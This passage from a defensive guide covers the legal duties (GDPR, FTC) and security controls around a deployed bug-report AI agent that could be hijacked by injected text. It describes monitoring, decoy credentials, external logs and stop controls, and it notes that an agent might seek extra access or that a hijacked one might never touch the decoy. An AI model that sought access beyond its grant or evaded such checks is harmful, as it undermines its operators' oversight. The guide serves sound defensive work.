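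#### GDPR Article 32

Article 32 of the GDPR is the EU rule most likely to apply to a deploying team now, because bug reports often contain names, email addresses and logs with users' data. The organisation that decides why and how to process this data is the controller, and a vendor that processes it on the controller's behalf is the processor. Both must choose security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost, and test them regularly.

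A data leak alone doesn't prove a breach of Article 32 of the GDPR, but the controller has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. The EU's Court of Justice held this in December 2023, in a case about the hacked Bulgarian revenue agency. A team whose agent leaked personal data would therefore need records of what it had restricted and tested. It might struggle to justify giving the agent broad access after six national agencies had advised against it. No published decision appears to have tested this argument on a hijacked agent.

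#### Reasonable security in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that sets security requirements for agents. The FTC uses Section 5 of the FTC Act against companies whose weak security causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the harm. It can also act against false claims, so a vendor that exaggerated how well its agent resists attack could be liable even if its security were reasonable.

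The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, is a useful precedent, although no agent was involved. According to the FTC, an attacker got into an executive's GitHub account, found cloud credentials in the company's code and stole data about roughly 2.5 million people. The FTC's final order in 2023 required a security programme and bound the chief executive personally. A hijacked agent that found credentials in a repository could cause the same kind of loss, and a company could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the risk.

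However, "reasonable" is a vague standard. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable security without saying what the company had to do. The FTC Act also doesn't generally cover non-profits or unpaid maintainers, though some state laws may.

### What the vendor must do and what the team must do

The laws and the guidance suggest roughly this division of work:

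| Matter | Vendor | Deploying team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in the harness | Fix them and say which versions they affect | Install fixed versions and check that they are running |
| The model's resistance to injection | Train and test the model | Assume that it will sometimes fail |
| Default settings | Make them safe | Check them and tighten them for hostile text |
| Access | Offer narrow permissions | Decide what the agent can reach |
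| Records | Keep what a hosted agent read and requested | Keep the logs of every service the agent used |
| Incidents | Warn affected customers and share evidence | Revoke access in its own systems and warn its own users |

Vendors and researchers dispute parts of this division, as Wiz and Anthropic did over misleading approval dialogs, but a contract can settle some of it in advance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop called for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notices. According to the National Law Review's summary, NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile advises organisations to include key suppliers in incident planning. A volunteer project can't negotiate terms with a large vendor, so it should choose a vendor that publishes its fixes and keep its own copies of any evidence it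 would need.

### Before deployment: inventory, owner and tests

An inventory should list each agent's model, harness version, plugins, inputs and accounts, and each account's permissions. Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises listing every non-human identity and the trust between services. He also advises teams to map their data flows, write down how the system fails, and draw up a decision tree showing what they can isolate without breaking production. For the bug-report agent, this might fit on two pages.

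Each agent also needs a named owner, one person who receives its alerts and can shut it down without asking anyone. If the owner is unreachable at weekends, the team should name a deputy or not run the agent then. The owner keeps the threat model up to date and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Tests should check whether the controls block the damage, not whether the model refuses. NIST's early evaluation tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark. Evaluations like this are good for comparing models, but when a model refuses to publish a release, the release service never receives a request, so the test can't show whether the service would have rejected it.

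A team can avoid this problem by telling a test agent to attempt each harmful outcome, or by using a script to make the same requests with the agent's rights. For the bug-report agent, using harmless targets, the tests could be:

| Harm | What the tester attempts | Result that passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile release | Publish an empty test package with whatever the agent can use | The release service refuses |
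| Stolen data | Send a marked dummy file to an unlisted address | The connection fails |
| Change to the main branch | Push a harmless marked change | The code-hosting site rejects it |
| Change to release settings | Put a marked edit in the patch | The export program rejects the patch |
| Lasting access | Leave a marked file for the next job | The next machine doesn't contain it |

These tests don't need hundreds of repetitions, because a fixed rule should give the same result each time. After each blocked attempt, the tester should look for another route to the same outcome. The tester may use another agent to help, but the October practices warn against this where an out-of-scope action could harm critical systems. The team should repeat the tests after any change to the harness, plugins, credentials or network rules.

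The six agencies also recommend increasing autonomy in stages. The bug-report agent could sort reports for its first month, then write patches without publishing them, and open pull requests only after that.

### During operation: logs, decoys and a stop control

The team should store logs where the agent can't change or delete them. A program outside the agent's machine can record every tool call, including refused ones, along with network requests and the versions in use. The code-hosting site and release service also keep records, which are especially valuable because the agent doesn't write them. If the agent's output describes only reading a file, but the site's records show that the agent's account created a branch, the team should rely on the site's records.

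Keeping logs for 90 days may not be long enough. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach by its agents 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. With 90-day retention, the Australian responders would have had six days to save logs from the first day of the breach, and the companies in the Google case would probably have lost theirs.

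Keeping logs longer increases the risk of exposing the personal data and secrets they can contain. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants saw a conflict between preserving evidence and protecting this information. A team can reduce the risk by removing credentials before storage, restricting who may read the logs and setting a deletion date. The logs also contain attacker-controlled text, so an agent that helps investigate them needs the same limits as the agent under investigation.

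A decoy credential, a type of "canary", is a fake secret that grants no access and has no legitimate use. The team puts one on the agent's machine and sets up an alert for any attempt to use it. An alert almost always means that something is wrong, whether an attacker stole the decoy or the agent went looking for extra access. Network rules may block the agent from reaching the service that would detect its use, so the proxy should also check for the decoy in any outgoing requests it can inspect. Alerting whenever a program reads the decoy would be less reliable, because an ordinary disk search could trigger the alert. A hijacked agent may never touch the decoy, so a lack of alerts doesn't show that the agent is safe.

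A stop control has to work from outside the agent and do more than end one process. Participants in NIST's workshop noted that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can access several services. For the bug-report agent, one command should cut the machine's network connection, revoke the agent's credentials, cancel queued jobs and close the program that opens pull requests. The command should run automatically when someone uses the decoy or when monitoring fails, since an agent can do a lot of damage before a person reads an alert. The team should rehearse it every few months and measure how long each credential keeps working after the command runs.

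Destroying a disposable machine also destroys evidence, so the stop command should disconnect the machine and save a copy of its disk before deleting anything.

### After a suspected hijack

For the bug-report agent, the response to a suspected hijack could go like this:

1. Stop the agent and any similar agents that may have read the same text, and save the evidence.
2. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, even if the logs show no misuse.
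3. Rebuild the machine image, harness and plugins from verified versions.
4. Inspect everything the agent wrote since it first read the suspicious text.
5. Notify the people affected and any authority that the law requires.

The vendor can't complete the second step for the team. According to TechRadar's article, a laboratory following the October practices should revoke the credentials it controls, which don't include the tokens and app permissions that a customer issued.

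The team should inspect branches, pull requests, comments, published packages, build caches and saved memories. It should also look for new access keys, automatic notifications to outside addresses and notes that another agent might read. If the team can't establish when the hijack began, it should go back to the last point when independent records show the agent behaving normally.

The October practices recommend checking, before restarting the agent, that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The team should replay the recorded tool calls against the new controls on a test system and confirm that they block the harmful ones. Running the model again on the same report is a poor test, because it may choose different actions and make the problem look fixed. The team should also check that the logs, alerts and stop control work, and the owner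 should record why the remaining risk is acceptable.

Notification can't wait until these steps are finished. If personal data has leaked, the GDPR requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people concerned. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. A team that sells a product containing the library may also have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline. If no personal data is involved, the maintainers of the free library may have no legal deadline. But if a hostile release went out, they should immediately tell users which versions to remove and which credentials to replace.
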